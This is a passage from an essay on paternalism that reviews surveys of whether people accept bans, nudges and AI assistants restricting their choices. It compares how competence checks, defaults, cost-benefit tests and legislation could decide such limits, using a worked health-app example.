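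More than 85% of the 8,004 participants in the first experiment were willing to give the information, but only about a third would remove the choice. It made little difference whether the worker had miscalculated the odds or received false information. Republicans and other participants decided in much the same way.

Respect for freedom explains only part of this result. From a second experiment, the researchers estimated that 34.4% of people would help only in ways that left the worker free to choose, while 52.9% cared only about the worker's welfare. A third of this second group disagreed with the worker about which option was better. They may have noticed that the gamble was worth $5 on average, more than the sure payment. Someone who opposes a ban may therefore object to coercion or think the banned option is better.

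The stakes were also tiny, and participants were deciding for strangers. People might be more willing to remove a choice that could kill someone, and less willing to accept a restriction on themselves. Participants who removed the choice were not necessarily endorsing hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense, because the worker had made a factual mistake.

The preference for milder methods extends beyond the United States. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries for *Paternalism Across the World* and found the same preference overall, though it varied strikingly between and within countries. Some people object to mild methods too. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) found that most participants in three countries accepted government nudges, but a substantial share preferred that the government only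 provide information.

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of AI assistants with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios. People broadly accepted mild paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. Even when they disliked such actions, they did not always see them as reducing their autonomy.

A company should not take users' silence as consent. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* argues that because AI systems are opaque, users may not notice a restriction and so never feel the irritation that would make them object. Some ChatGPT users, for example, may not have noticed when OpenAI sent their messages to another model. A survey that tells people about a restriction and then asks whether they accept it would be better evidence of consent than a low number of complaints.

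### Who knows enough to use each method

| Method | What the decision-maker needs to know | Who is best placed to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence threshold | Whether this person understands the danger and can weigh it | Someone who can question the person; a model can do part of this |
| Default with an opt-out | What informed users would choose, and who leaves the default | A company with usage data |
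| Cost-benefit test | How many people make the mistake, and what it costs them and others | A legislature or regulator that can combine records from many sources |
| Limit set in advance | What the person wanted when calm, and what has changed since | The person, with a model asking about any change |
| Collective decision | Who is affected, what they want and how strongly | The group's representatives, or a legislature if outsiders are at risk |

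Unlike a statute, a model can question an individual user. It can ask her to explain what might happen if she stopped taking her medicine, and notice that she has confused two drugs. But it cannot examine her, and she can tell it whatever she thinks will get an answer. It also cannot tell from one conversation how often people who talk like her come to harm.

The company can work that out and make the model's questions far more useful. Suppose it finds that 80 of the 100 health app users who would make the mistake show a certain warning sign in conversation, as do 180 of the other 900. Blocking the feature only for people who show the sign would prevent 80 mistakes, worth 4,000, with a total loss of 720 to the 180 others. The net gain of 3,280 is higher than for the ban, or for the default when 40 of the 100 switch it off. Those 180 people could still fairly complain that the company had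 misjudged them, so they should be able to challenge the block.

Even a company with excellent usage data rarely learns what happens after a user closes the app. A legislature can order hospitals, insurers and rival companies to supply this information, and can make a limit apply to every company at once. But many laws take longer to pass than GPT-4o spent as ChatGPT's default model, so a law based on one model's opt-out rates could be out of date before it took effect. Legislators could instead require companies to report how many high-risk users switch off each safeguard, and let independent researchers check the figures. American banks already knew which customers overdrew most often, and used that knowledge to decide whom to call.
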